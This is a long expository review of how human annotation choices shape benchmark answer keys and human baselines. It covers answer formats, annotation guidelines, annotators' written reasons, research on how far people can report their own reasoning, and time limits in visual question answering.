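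Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven of the benchmarks and compared their scores on test questions with and without the pattern. They scored answers with F1, a measure out of 100 that gives partial credit. On the six benchmarks where they tested two sizes of a model called T5, the smaller version averaged about 53 on patterned questions and 48 on unpatterned ones. The larger version averaged about 55 and 53, and did better on the unpatterned questions in three of the six. Larger models weren't always less affected, since both sizes of another model, BART, had a gap of about five points.

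These gaps can inflate a benchmark's overall score. On Quoref, the smaller T5 scored 86.7 on questions with the pattern and 73.1 on the rest. Since 60% of the test questions have the pattern, its overall score is about 81, eight points higher than its score on the other questions.

A result from DROP, a benchmark that requires arithmetic on facts in a passage, suggests that models don't do better on patterned questions only because those questions are easier. A model trained only on DROP's patterned questions ("How many yards…", "How many field goals…") scored 75.7 on test questions of that kind and 31.8 on the others. After training on all the questions, it scored 76.0 on the patterned questions and 78.9 on the others, so the unpatterned questions weren't harder for a model trained on them. Part of the improvement may come from learning new types of answer, because the answer to a "how many"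 question is always a number and other questions can have a name as the answer.

The sizes of these gaps are a poor guide to current models. T5 and BART are much weaker, and they could learn the test's patterns because they had trained on thousands of questions from the same dataset. Current models are often tested without that training. The test is also narrow, which remains a problem even with better models. If most of a benchmark's questions ask for a name, a high score is mainly evidence of how well a model answers that kind of question.

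In *LINGO*, Arunkumar, Sharma and colleagues (2023) extended the concern to the instructions people write for models. They built a tool that lets people compare the examples in their instructions with the test items and see how a model performs when the instructions change. Three of the five practitioners they surveyed before building it said that the best instructions for a model may not be the best ones for people. If they are right, a comparison between people and models may be unfair even when both get identical instructions.

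Examples can affect labelling more directly by showing annotators where one label ends and another begins. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people to move a slider to show how likely one sentence was to be true given another. In all three of their examples, the given sentence described a woman on a beach with her feet in the water. The correct position was far right for "The woman is outside", far left for "The woman is in her living room", and the centre for "The woman has brown hair". The researchers explained that "we can be very confident" in the first two judgements, which encourages annotators to think about probability instead of logical necessity. None of the examples covered a sentence that is likely but not certain, such as the one about the museum's visitors, so annotators had to decide for themselves how far to move the slider in those cases.

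### Adding "kinda right" to the options

Annotators can only express a judgement if one of the available answers fits it. In their experiment with the cat and dog cards, Jasbi and colleagues randomly assigned 200 people to one of four groups. One group had two possible answers, and another also had "neither". The third had "kinda right" and "kinda wrong" instead of "neither", and the fourth had all five options.

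When the card showed both a cat and a dog, people judged the guesses "There is a cat or a dog on the card" and "There is a cat on the card". The second guess is true if it means "at least a cat" and false if it means "only a cat". The narrower readings are "not both" for the first guess and "only a cat" for the second. In the table, the strict method counts only "wrong" as evidence of these readings, while the lenient method counts every answer except "right".

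| Number of options | "A cat or a dog", strict | "A cat or a dog", lenient | "A cat", strict | "A cat", lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 38% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 23% | 34% | 8% | 20% |
| 4 | 6% | 61% | 2% | 73% |
| 5 | 6% | 63% | 2% | 76% |

With five options, the estimated share of "not both" readings is either 6% or 63%, and most of the difference comes from people who chose "kinda right". The table suggests that, with only two options, some of those people would have called the guess right and others would have called it wrong. The differences between two and three options are less certain, because Jasbi and colleagues found clear statistical evidence of a change only with four and five.

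The number of options affects which narrower reading looks more common. With two options, "not both" appears much more common than "only a cat" (38% to 14%), but with five options and the lenient method, "only a cat" appears more common (76% to 63%). Jasbi and colleagues tested "or" and "a cat" but not "some", so the size of the effect on "not all" readings remains unknown, though they expect a similar pattern.

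Extra options may change people's judgements as well as reveal them. Some guesses named two animals when the card showed only one, such as "a cat and a dog" for a card with only a cat. Nearly everyone with two or three options called these guesses wrong. With four options, only 46% did, while 32% chose "kinda wrong" and 19% "kinda right". Those who chose a "kinda" option presumably knew that there was no dog on the card. The word "kinda" seems to have led them to judge how close the guess was instead of whether it was true.

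Jasbi and colleagues suggest that people estimate how likely a cooperative speaker would be to use the sentence to describe the card, then compare that estimate with one or more thresholds. With two options there is one threshold, and anything above it is "right". With five options there are four thresholds, so the same estimate can lead to "kinda right". If this is correct, people don't hold one reading or the other, and there may be no fixed share of annotators with each reading, such as the share q in the calculations about the elephant sentence. They present the explanation as a sketch, and their experiment didn't test it against the alternatives.

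The answer format can also hide other influences. *Scalar Implicatures* (2019), a collection of research on such readings, summarises an experiment that varied the social context in which people judged sentences. The context changed how tolerant people were of uninformative sentences when they had two answers to choose from, but not when they could give a graded answer.

A slider records finer distinctions than three labels do, but more options are not always better, because people use sliders differently. One person's "fairly likely" may be further to the right than another's. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski corrected for this by rescaling each person's answers in a batch to have the same average and spread. But if a batch happened to consist mostly of true inferences, a score of zero after rescaling would mean "true" and not "can't tell". The answer format can also affect accuracy, as it does when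 people answer questions about images.

### Whose judgement detailed guidelines record

Detailed guidelines raise agreement, but a bad rule can easily produce high agreement too. If the guidelines said to mark every post longer than 100 characters as hateful, annotators would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would not measure hate. The 93.7% agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment shows that people can apply those guidelines consistently, but it doesn't show whether the guidelines capture hate speech.

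Guidelines could raise agreement by settling doubtful posts the way most people already leaned, or by overruling the majority. Röttger and colleagues' agreement figures aren't enough to tell which happened. But kappa's correction for chance depends on how common each label is, so the figures imply that the less common label made up about 21% of the opinion group's answers and 17% of the guidelines group's. If it was the same label in both groups, the guidelines didn't greatly change how often people called posts hateful. They could still have changed which posts people called hateful, which could be checked using the labels the researchers released.

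Replacing annotators' judgement is a loss only if the answer key was supposed to record it. When a company wants to know whether a model follows its policy, the key should contain the designers' standard, and an annotator's own opinion is a source of error. The same is true of many questions of fact, where guidelines can pass on expertise that annotators lack. But if the key is supposed to represent what people find hateful or what they would infer from a sentence, strict guidelines make the labels more reliable but less valid. The model then scores higher for agreeing with the designers, even though the labels came from a crowd.

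Röttger and colleagues make a good argument for detailed guidelines, which is that outsiders can read them and object to the standard they contain. Light instructions don't keep the designers' views out of a dataset, since the designers still choose the examples and answer options, and these are harder to dispute than a written rule. But writing one standard has a political risk, because it may ignore the views of minorities who had no part in drafting it.

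Guidelines can't cover every case, and longer ones are harder to use. Röttger and colleagues mention a 300-page set of rules for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees described how hard it is to make guidelines comprehensive without making them too long. When no rule covers a case, annotators use their own judgement, and some biases persist even when there is a rule. Röttger and colleagues cite a study in which targeted instructions reduced but didn't eliminate racial bias in hate speech labels.

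More detailed instructions help only with certain problems. Harvey and colleagues call an item *ambiguous* when the instructions don't contain enough information to determine its label, and *impossible* when the item doesn't contain enough information. If annotators don't know whether sarcasm counts as hateful, a new rule will help. If a post replies to a missing message and could be either a joke or a threat, a rule such as "when in doubt, choose not hateful" will make annotators agree, but they still won't know what the post meant.

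Despite these limits, research teams have strong incentives to pursue agreement. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees often prioritized it even when they thought it a poor measure of quality, partly because outsiders expect a high figure. This emphasis can harm annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated low agreement as a sign of careless work and refused to pay large numbers of people, when unclear instructions or items were the more likely cause.

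A team can estimate how far its guidelines replace annotators' judgement by having similar people label a sample of the items without them, as Röttger and colleagues did with their opinion group. If the majority label for an item is the same in both groups, the guidelines have mostly reduced disagreement among annotators, but if it differs, the official label reflects a decision by the designers. Someone using the benchmark would need to know the reason for that decision before counting a model's answer as a mistake.

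## What annotators' own explanations can recover

The most direct way to find out what an annotator meant by a label is to ask. Several research teams have collected a written reason with each label, and these reasons show interpretations and mistakes that can't be seen from the labels alone. They are weaker evidence of what actually led annotators to their answers.

### VariErr's two rounds

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used annotators' written reasons to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement. Its dataset, VariErr, covers 500 sentence pairs from MultiNLI on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The four annotators were the paper's first author and master's students in computational linguistics.

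In the first round, each annotator chose one or more of the three labels for a pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label they chose. They could also answer "I don't know". The work took about 26 hours per person and produced 1,933 labels with reasons.

At least a month later, the same four people judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own. The reasons appeared without names, and each judge saw every reason written about a pair. The judges said whether each reason made sense for its label, again with the option "I don't know".

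In one pair, the first sentence says that an unnamed group made little effort to convert local people or expand inland, even though there were Jesuits in Asia. The second says that the Jesuit presence helped convert local people and so allowed expansion. All four annotators chose contradiction, but annotator 1 also chose entailment and wrote: "Both premise and hypothesis suggest that the speaker does not understand." Neither sentence is about a speaker's understanding, so this reason may have been meant for another item. In the second round all four annotators, including annotator 1, rejected it. Without the reason, the entailment label would have looked like a real disagreement about how the two sentences relate.

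The reasons for contradiction are harder to interpret. Annotator 2 wrote that the group did not try to expand, but answered "I don't know" when judging this reason in the second round. They still accepted the other three reasons for contradiction, so they had apparently lost confidence in their reason but not in the label. Annotators 1 and 3 wrote that the Jesuits made little effort, although the sentence seems to be about somebody else's lack of effort. All four annotators accepted both reasons. Having annotators judge each other's reasons won't expose a misreading that they all share or overlook.

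Across the dataset, annotators endorsed 88.6% of their own labels and reasons, and 82.8% were endorsed by at least two of the other three annotators. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that annotators identified their own errors on 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%). This figure seems to include every pair on which someone failed to endorse a reason they had written, even if another annotator stood by the same label. The paper's formal definition is stricter and counts a label as an error only if nobody who chose it for that pair endorses their own reason for it. By that definition, 129 of 878 labels were errors (counting each label once per pair), so at most 26% of the pairs contained one.

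Removing doubtful labels raised agreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two annotators and, in the version they used, counts overlapping sets of labels as partial agreement. Alpha was 0.35 for the original labels, 0.50 for those that the annotators who gave them still endorsed, and 0.69 for those that a majority of the other annotators endorsed. The last figure is high partly because that filter removes the labels most of the group disagreed with. The pairs still had an average of 1.28 different labels, down from 1.76 at the start.

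### Slips and changed minds

Treating a withdrawn label as an error seems right for the entailment label on the Jesuit pair. But annotators saw everyone's reasons before they judged their own, so some may have changed their minds and withdrawn a label that had been sincere and defensible.

Another pair is about the price of newspaper inserts. The first sentence says that they might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. Annotator 2 chose contradiction because the first sentence gives a price in cents. Two others chose neutral, and one of them pointed out that the first sentence gives only the low end of the price range. In the second round, annotator 2 rejected their own label and accepted both neutral ones. They had probably overlooked something and corrected it after seeing a colleague's reason.

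The next case looks more like a change of mind. One sentence says that students of human misery "can savor its underlying sadness and futility", and the other says that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. Annotator 1 chose neutral because the students might not be delighted, while annotator 2 chose entailment because "savor" implies delight. In the second round, annotator 1 rejected their own label and accepted annotator 2's. Annotator 1's original label doesn't look like a slip, since the other two annotators both accepted the reason for it. Neutral would have been classed as an error on this pair if annotator 3 hadn't also chosen it and stood by it.

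VariErr's totals suggest that other annotators often endorse neutral labels that the original annotator later withdraws. Annotators did not endorse 61 of their own neutral labels and reasons, and the published counts imply that a majority of the other annotators endorsed 35 of those 61. For the other two labels, the majority mostly rejected what the original annotator rejected. The withdrawal of a neutral label is therefore poor evidence that the label was a mistake.

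Other explanations are that an annotator may have become stricter in the meantime, or may no longer have understood a terse reason they wrote months before. In a statistical reanalysis, Chew and colleagues found that certain pairs of annotators consistently accepted or rejected each other's labels, which fits stable differences of interpretation better than random slips.

An extra step would have helped to separate these explanations. Annotators could have labelled the pairs again before seeing any reasons, then judged their own reasons, and only then read everyone else's. Other people's reasons couldn't have caused a label to change at the first step, but they probably caused any change that appeared only at the last. This still wouldn't show which answer was better, because an annotator who was persuaded may have realised they were wrong, as annotator 2 seems to have done with the newspaper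 inserts.

Rare labels are more likely to be errors, but many are not. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested this using labels that an earlier project had collected from 100 crowdworkers for each of these pairs. Of the 100 VariErr labels that the fewest crowdworkers had chosen, 35 were errors by the formal definition, compared with about 15 expected by chance. For each of the other 65, at least one annotator still endorsed their own reason. Ranking the labels by the other annotators' second-round judgements found more errors, with 47 in the top 100. However, these annotators had read the same reasons as the annotators who gave the labels, and the same arguments may have swayed both.

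### The same label for different reasons

Explanations can also show that annotators who chose the same label did so for different reasons. LiveNLI, the dataset that includes the museum pair, has 1,415 explanations from 48 crowdworkers for 122 pairs. In one pair, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the text is about winter, not summer. Another chose it after reasoning that someone who hates dead foliage in winter probably loves summer, when everything is alive.

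The first annotator assumed that both sentences must be about the same season, while the second guessed at the speaker's tastes. They would probably disagree about "I'm so sick of autumn". The first would presumably choose contradiction again, but the second might expect a person who dislikes dead leaves to dislike autumn too. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* identifies 16 cases, in about 13% of the pairs, where people chose the same label for very different reasons.

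Annotators sometimes answered different questions about the same pair. In one pair, the text says that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The second sentence says that he has a very large following among pundits because of this view. Some annotators considered whether the following was large. One chose entailment because "most pundits" is a lot of people, and another chose neutral because "most" could mean two out of three. Others took the large following for granted and considered whether his view on air strikes caused it. Such differences appeared in 28 of the 122 pairs. Linguists who had earlier studied many of the same pairs had no category for them.

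Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, measured how often people share a type of reason. A trained annotator sorted the explanations in VariErr and LiveNLI into eight categories. Six are based on the text:

- what a word or phrase refers to
- grammar
- word meaning
- what a speaker implies
- a logical conflict
- the absence of some information

The other two are factual knowledge and inferences from general knowledge. A second person sorted 100 explanations from each dataset and agreed well with the first (kappas of about 0.8).

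Hong and colleagues then took items that the same four people had labelled and compared their reasons in pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which both reasons were in the same category.

| How the four labels split | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 76% | 62% |
| Three and one | 60% | 56% |
| Two and two | 56% | 60% |
| Two, one and one | 50% | 54% |

Even when all four people chose the same label, 24% of the comparisons in VariErr and 38% in LiveNLI involved different types of reason. In LiveNLI, people who agreed completely on the label were only slightly more likely to share a type of reason than people who split three ways. These percentages are rough measures of how differently people think, because each explanation went into only one category and someone with two reasons in mind may have written down just one.

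People can also give the same reason for different labels. In one pair, the text describes an author's hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the claim is that the hunches weren't realistic. One LiveNLI annotator noted that the text has no information about whether they were realistic, and chose neutral. Another wrote that the text did not state that they were unrealistic, and chose contradiction. Both noticed the same gap in the text, but they seem to have differed on when a statement counts as false. A clearer definition of the labels could resolve this disagreement, but it wouldn't settle whether "savor" implies delight.

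Some of the variation comes from individual habits. Among the LiveNLI annotators in Hong and colleagues' study, one relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of their explanations and another in only 16%. But a person's reasons also depend on the evidence. Riedler and colleagues had the same five people judge each caption twice, first against a text and then against the photo that the text described. They examined 850 before-and-after explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. The person kept the same label in 391 cases, and in 157 of those (about 40%) they gave a new reason for it.

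### Reasons supplied by someone else

In all these datasets, the people who chose the labels also explained them, but many other datasets lack such explanations. In e-SNLI, a large set of explanations for SNLI, workers saw the official label and explained why it was correct. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, point out that such explanations may not reflect how the original annotators decided. The explanations also omit the reasons for minority labels. For the umbrella pair from SNLI, e-SNLI's workers would have had to explain "neutral", and nobody would have explained the votes for entailment and contradiction.

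Experts are not necessarily good at guessing annotators' reasons either. The linguists had earlier classified the likely causes of disagreement for 110 of the LiveNLI pairs. When one of LiveNLI's creators reclassified those pairs using what annotators had written, agreement between the two classifications was only 0.30 on Krippendorff's alpha. Some of the gap may be due to the new category for pairs where annotators answered different questions, or to one person doing the second classification. Annotators broadly gave the kinds of reasons the linguists had expected, but often for different pairs.

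Annotators' explanations can also keep researchers from discarding good labels. Jiang and colleagues included 12 pairs, among them the museum pair, on which the original MultiNLI annotators had been unanimous. They planned to use these pairs to filter out inattentive annotators, but dropped the plan because annotators who chose a different label often had a good reason for it. They found only six responses, on three pairs, in which the explanation showed that the annotator had misread the sentences. That is a tiny share of the total, though a misreading is visible only if it affects what the annotator writes.

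LiveNLI's instructions required explanations to be at least ten words long, add new information and refer to specific parts of the sentences. They also told annotators to avoid remarks such as "Just because X doesn't mean Y" and to spell out the possible meanings of any statement they found ambiguous. These rules make the explanations more informative, but they may have led people to produce arguments that had played no part in their decision. Having to write a reason may also change the label. The museum pair's labels varied more in LiveNLI than in MultiNLI, but LiveNLI also had different annotators, who could each give several labels and were asked what was "most likely" to be true, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from writing explanations.

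### How far people can report their own reasoning

An annotator's explanation of a label is useful only if the annotator knows why they chose it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often don't know why they made a judgement. In their view, someone explaining a judgement may be naming a plausible cause rather than remembering how they reached it. Such explanations are sometimes correct, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

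One of the experiments they describe, by Bem and McConnell, tested whether people notice when they change their minds. The researchers recorded people's opinions on a topic and had them write an essay against their own view. People who believe they chose freely to write such an essay typically move towards the position it defends, while people who had no choice don't. A week after the first measurement, the researchers asked participants for their current opinion and the one they had held a week earlier. The control group remembered accurately, but the people whose opinions had shifted said their earlier opinion was the same as their new one.

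If annotators are like these participants, they can change their minds without noticing, so asking VariErr's annotators whether they had slipped or changed their minds would not have reliably shown which had happened. The labels and reasons they recorded in the first round are better evidence of what they thought then.

In Nisbett and Wilson's most famous experiment, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Philosophers still argue about what this proves. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) contends that sceptics about introspection are wrong about what it should be able to reveal in this case. Experimental work also stalled for a long time. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues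 wrote that no research programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, although theirs was perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness studies.

In Johansson's experiments, participants chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

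In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty online workers compared pairs of AI answers, picked the better one in each pair, and explained their choice on the next page. Four times per worker, that page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Workers failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps. One worker had picked an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by referring to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

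Wu's result is strong evidence that a fluent, specific explanation can have nothing to do with the choice it supposedly explains, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary explanations. The workers could no longer see the other answer when they wrote, and some of their explanations matched their original choice rather than the swapped text. Some workers described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards but had not objected to any of the swaps as they happened. Many of the choices may also have been close, because workers agreed with the existing labels for these answers only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An annotator who has just decided that "winter" contradicts "summer" would probably be harder to fool.

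### When a report is trustworthy

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepted many of the findings against self-report but thought that researchers had asked the wrong questions. People can report what they are paying attention to. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem puts into words what is already on their mind, without having to infer anything about themselves. If a researcher asks about something the person never attended to, such as the causes of a preference, the person has to infer an answer, which may be wrong.

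An annotator who has just finished a task may remember parts of how they did it. After a long series of similar tasks, they remember little about any one of them, and the steps may have become so automatic that there is little to remember. Questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" encourage people to construct a general account.

Ericsson and Simon also suggest a way to judge whether someone remembers how they solved a problem. Someone can agree that they broke the problem into smaller goals without remembering anything. They are more likely to be remembering if they immediately name a specific goal that was relevant to the problem and fits the other evidence about how they solved it.

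By these standards, the reasons in VariErr and LiveNLI fall in the middle. Annotators wrote them item by item, with the sentences in front of them, which is much better than giving a general account at the end. But they were justifying a label, not thinking aloud, and Ericsson and Simon warn that people may not have direct access to their reasons. An explanation that points to a particular word is more credible than a general one, and a follow-up item like the one about autumn could test it.

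Nisbett and Wilson's theory leads to similar advice. They expect people to report the real cause accurately when it is noticeable and seems plausible, as with a word such as "winter". Few annotators would think to mention the order of the answer options or the item they had just finished, and someone who was rushing to get paid has an obvious motive not to say so. Written reasons are therefore a much better guide to how someone read an item than to what they were trying to achieve.

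### Judging before and after seeing an answer

In both VariErr's second round and e-SNLI, people saw a label before giving their view. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, collected judgements both before and after showing people a label. Their benchmark tests whether AI shopping agents recover when a tool returns a plausible but false value. Two automatic labels record whether the agent's final answer solved the user's task and whether the agent noticed the problem and checked it. To validate these labels, the researchers recruited six university participants to review 100 of the agents' runs, with three independently reviewing each run.

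Participants first judged a run without seeing the automatic labels, and the software locked their answers. It then showed them each label with a rationale, and they marked whether they agreed.

| | Blind majority matched the automatic label | Individual responses that agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 76 of 100 | 252 of 300 (84%) |
| Problem noticed | 87 of 100 | 267 of 300 (89%) |

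The two columns aren't directly comparable, because one counts majority votes and the other counts individuals. For the first question, however, the published figures are enough to calculate a range for individual blind agreement. All three participants gave the same answer on 80 of the 100 runs, and the majority matched the automatic label on 76, so between 208 and 248 of the 300 blind answers (69% to 83%) matched the label. Agreement therefore rose by between 1 and 15 percentage points once people had seen the label and its rationale.

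It isn't clear whether the participants who came to agree with the model were correcting a mistake or deferring to its rationale. There is some reason to suspect mistakes, because participants were more lenient than the model, which produced the automatic labels. On 22 of the 24 runs where the two disagreed, the majority of participants judged that the agent had solved the task, and the model judged that it had not. The model required evidence for every important claim, and its rationale may have pointed out something participants had missed. They also had little time, since the recruitment notice described a task of about 50 minutes and each person reviewed 50 runs. But rushing would also have made it easy to approve a confidently worded rationale without checking it.

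Zhang and colleagues sensibly treat the blind answers as their main evidence and the later ones as a supplement. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a similar precaution in a study where experts label difficult passages and explain their choices. The researchers choose passages that at least one model has given a particular label, but hide that label from the experts to avoid biasing them.

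The order of these steps affects what an answer key can show. If people had seen RITE's labels only with the rationales, their 84% approval would have looked like human support for the model's judgements. In their blind answers, people considered the task solved on 89 of the 100 runs, while the model considered it solved on only 69, so an agent's measured success depends a good deal on whose standard the key uses.

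## How limits on time change human answers

The participants who checked RITE's labels had about a minute for each run, and might have answered differently with an hour. More time lets people see, remember and work out more. Someone who looks at a street photo for a tenth of a second may miss a cyclist they would easily find in ten seconds. Time can also affect how people read a question. Someone who judges "Some elephants are mammals" in a hurry may read "some" as "at least some", when a slower reader would have read it as "some but not all". Missing the cyclist is a mistake, but the hurried answer about elephants is correct if "some" means "at least some".

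### A glimpse compared with a longer look

*HumanVQA* measures how time affects what people see. The researchers took 960 questions about images, 96 from each of ten benchmarks, and reduced the options for each question to the correct answer and one wrong answer. Of the 153 participants, 100 did the main experiment online, 20 did it in person, and 33 answered some of the questions with their original options. Together they gave 35,136 answers.

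Each image stayed on the screen either for 80 milliseconds or until the participant chose to move on. In 80 milliseconds people can get the gist of a scene but generally can't move their eyes to another part of it. In some blocks participants read each question only after the image had gone, and in others they also read it beforehand. Every participant completed all four combinations of viewing time and question order. A patterned mask followed every image. Online participants first matched a box on the screen to a credit card so that the images had the same physical size on every monitor.

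Each question appeared in all four conditions, to different people. The table gives the online results.

| Time with the image | When people read the question | Correct answers | Items with a unanimous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | after the image | 66.9% | 21.6% |
| 80 milliseconds | before and after | 68.7% | 24.2% |
| as long as they wanted | after the image | 75.8% | 34.6% |
| as long as they wanted | before and after | 81.0% | 44.8% |

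Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people could take their time, but only 1.8 points when they had just a glimpse, which is barely distinguishable from zero. This makes sense because knowing the question helps people decide where to look, which is little use without time to look there. The total gap of 14 points varied between benchmarks, from about 7 points on SugarCrepe, which tests whether people notice small changes to a caption, to 24 on RealWorldQA, which has questions about everyday scenes.

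These gaps understate the effect of time, because someone who sees nothing useful still gets half the questions right by guessing. Suppose that people know the answer to a share k of the questions and guess the rest at random from n options:

share correct = k + (1 − k)/n

If people either knew the answer or guessed at random between two options, 66.9% correct means that they knew 34% of the answers, and 81.0% means that they knew 62%. This model is crude, since people often have a hunch, but it suggests that time and the question together nearly doubled what people could tell from an image.

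Even without a time limit, the median look lasted only between 1.8 and 2.7 seconds. The 81% is therefore what people achieve when they choose how long to look, and they might have done better with more effort.

### Thirteen models above people, or six

The researchers gave the same questions to 20 models. Thirteen outscored people who had only a glimpse and read the question afterwards, but only six outscored people who read the question first and looked freely. Based on the published accuracies for the other two conditions, thirteen models outscored people who read the question before a glimpse, and seven outscored people who looked freely and read the question afterwards, one of them by a tenth of a point. Viewing time therefore accounts for nearly all of the change in how many models outscored people.

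The seven models that were ahead of people in some conditions and behind in others scored between 69% and 76%, and most of them are small or old. The strongest model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 93.5% and was ahead of people in all four conditions, but its lead could still depend on limits that all four share.

There is good evidence that the size of images on screen was one such limit. Every model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong, even when those people knew the question and took their time. For the eleven most accurate models, 76% of these questions came from V\*, MME-RealWorld and RealWorldQA, which supplied only 30% of all questions. V\* and MME-RealWorld test details in high-resolution images, but the largest images in the experiment were 6.7 inches wide and people couldn't zoom in, so more time wouldn't have helped them find details too small to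 make out. On one V\* question, 13 of the 14 models that process image and question together were right, but no more than two of the five or so people in any condition were.

Models can't easily simulate people under time pressure. The researchers told 12 models to predict what a person would answer in each of the four conditions, for example after an 80-millisecond glimpse. The instruction changed 9% to 60% of a model's answers, but each model's accuracy varied by at most 3 points across the four conditions, while people's accuracy varied by 14 points.

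### Two answer options or four

Cutting each question down to two options could have created or exaggerated the effect of time. To check, the researchers gave 33 new participants 192 of the questions with their original options, an average of four per question. The last two columns of the table show the results of the guessing formula with n set to 2 and 4.

| Condition | Correct, two options | Correct, original options | Known, two options | Known, original options |
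|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse, question after | 59.2% | 41.1% | 18% | 21% |
| Glimpse, question before | 62.3% | 41.5% | 25% | 22% |
| Free look, question after | 67.2% | 51.0% | 34% | 35% |
| Free look, question before | 73.6% | 57.8% | 47% | 44% |

Restoring the original options lowered people's accuracy by 16 to 21 points, but the gap between the worst and best conditions hardly changed (14.4 points with two options, 16.7 with the original ones). Fewer lucky guesses can account for nearly all of the drop, since the estimated share of answers people knew stayed about the same.

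Models' scores also fell by a similar amount. The drop averaged about 18 points for models that process the image and question together and about 26 points, down to chance, for models that process them separately. A benchmark that gave people two options and models four would therefore put the models at a large disadvantage unrelated to vision.

### Published human scores

Three of the ten benchmarks already had a single published human score. The researchers compared those scores with their own results for people who knew the question and took their time.

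| Benchmark | Published human score | Score in the new experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| MMVP | 95.7% | 82.5% |
| V\* | 98.95% | 60.6% |

The comparison is approximate, because the published scores cover each whole benchmark in its original format and the new ones cover 96 questions with two options. But the differences in format should have made the published scores lower, because MMVP originally gave credit only if both questions in a pair were right, and V\* originally had more options. The V\* result of 60.6% is unusually close to guessing, which again suggests that people couldn't see the relevant details.

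The researchers don't criticize the earlier studies for these gaps, since those studies reported human scores to show that people could do the tasks. They point out that a study may have had a careful protocol without describing it. Still, nobody can reconstruct the conditions from the published reports. In *HumanVQA*'s audit of benchmark reports, GPT-4o located the relevant passages and an author checked every entry. Of the 49 reports with a human baseline, 28 don't give the number of participants, and the only one with a time limit is for a benchmark about long documents.

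For future baselines, the researchers recommend that people read the question first and look at the image for as long as they like. Of the four conditions, this is the closest to the usual way of testing models, and it produced the most consistent answers. People and models should get the same items, options and scoring. If small details matter, people should be able to zoom in or see the image at full resolution. If they can't, the report should describe the human score as limited by the display. Reports should state the viewing time, the order of question and image, the image size and resolution, the viewing distance, the answer format, the number of people per item and how much they agreed.

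This would make scores from different benchmarks easier to compare. The scores still wouldn't measure the best that people can do, and the researchers say explicitly that their recommended condition is not a ceiling.

### Altered images that mislead hurried people

An earlier experiment showed that a time limit can make people answer more like models. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail, such as a photo of a cat altered slightly so that a model classifies it as a dog. People normally still see a cat. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether people would still see the cat if they had very little time.

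The researchers used three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photo, they computed an alteration that would lead ten image classifiers to label it as the other category in the pair. The 38 participants saw each photo for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of masks. Participants then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons.

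People made more mistakes on the altered photos than on the originals. Some participants worked on more than one pair of categories, and accuracy was lower on the altered photos in 69 of the 91 combinations of participant and pair. The alterations might have just made the photos harder to see, so Elsayed and colleagues also turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the photo. The flipped alterations lowered accuracy less, although the difference was borderline for spiders and snakes.

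Another test gives clearer evidence that the alterations pushed people towards a particular answer. People had to choose between two categories for a photo that belonged to neither. For example, they had to label a photo of an airplane "cat" or "dog" after it had been altered to make models choose "dog". They chose the targeted category more than half the time for all three pairs of categories.

When people had no time limit, the alterations generally didn't change what they saw. Elsayed and colleagues relied on this to decide which answers were mistakes. They treated the label people gave the unaltered photo as correct, and assumed the alteration was too small to change the true category because people who had time still saw the same animal. Unhurried answers in their experiment are therefore closer to the truth partly by definition. If an alteration made unhurried people see a dog too,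 researchers couldn't use this definition to tell whether it had fooled them or had turned the photo into a picture of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues note that research on fooling people with unlimited time would need a better source of ground truth than people's own labels.

### Less time, fewer "not all" readings

Time affects how people judge the elephant sentence, even though there is nothing hidden in it to find. In the last of the four experiments in *Some utterances are underinformative*, Bott and Noveck limited how long people had to judge such sentences and didn't tell them what "some" meant. Khorsheed, Price and van Tiel (2022) report in *Sources of cognitive cost in scalar implicature processing* that the limit was either 900 or 3,000 milliseconds, and that people gave fewer "not all" answers under the shorter one.

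This test compared two theories of how people interpret "some". In the first, people automatically think of "not all" and have to cancel it to reach "at least some", so less time should leave more people with the "not all" reading. In the second, people start with "at least some" and add "not all" only if it seems worth the effort, so less time should leave fewer people with that reading. The result supports the second theory.

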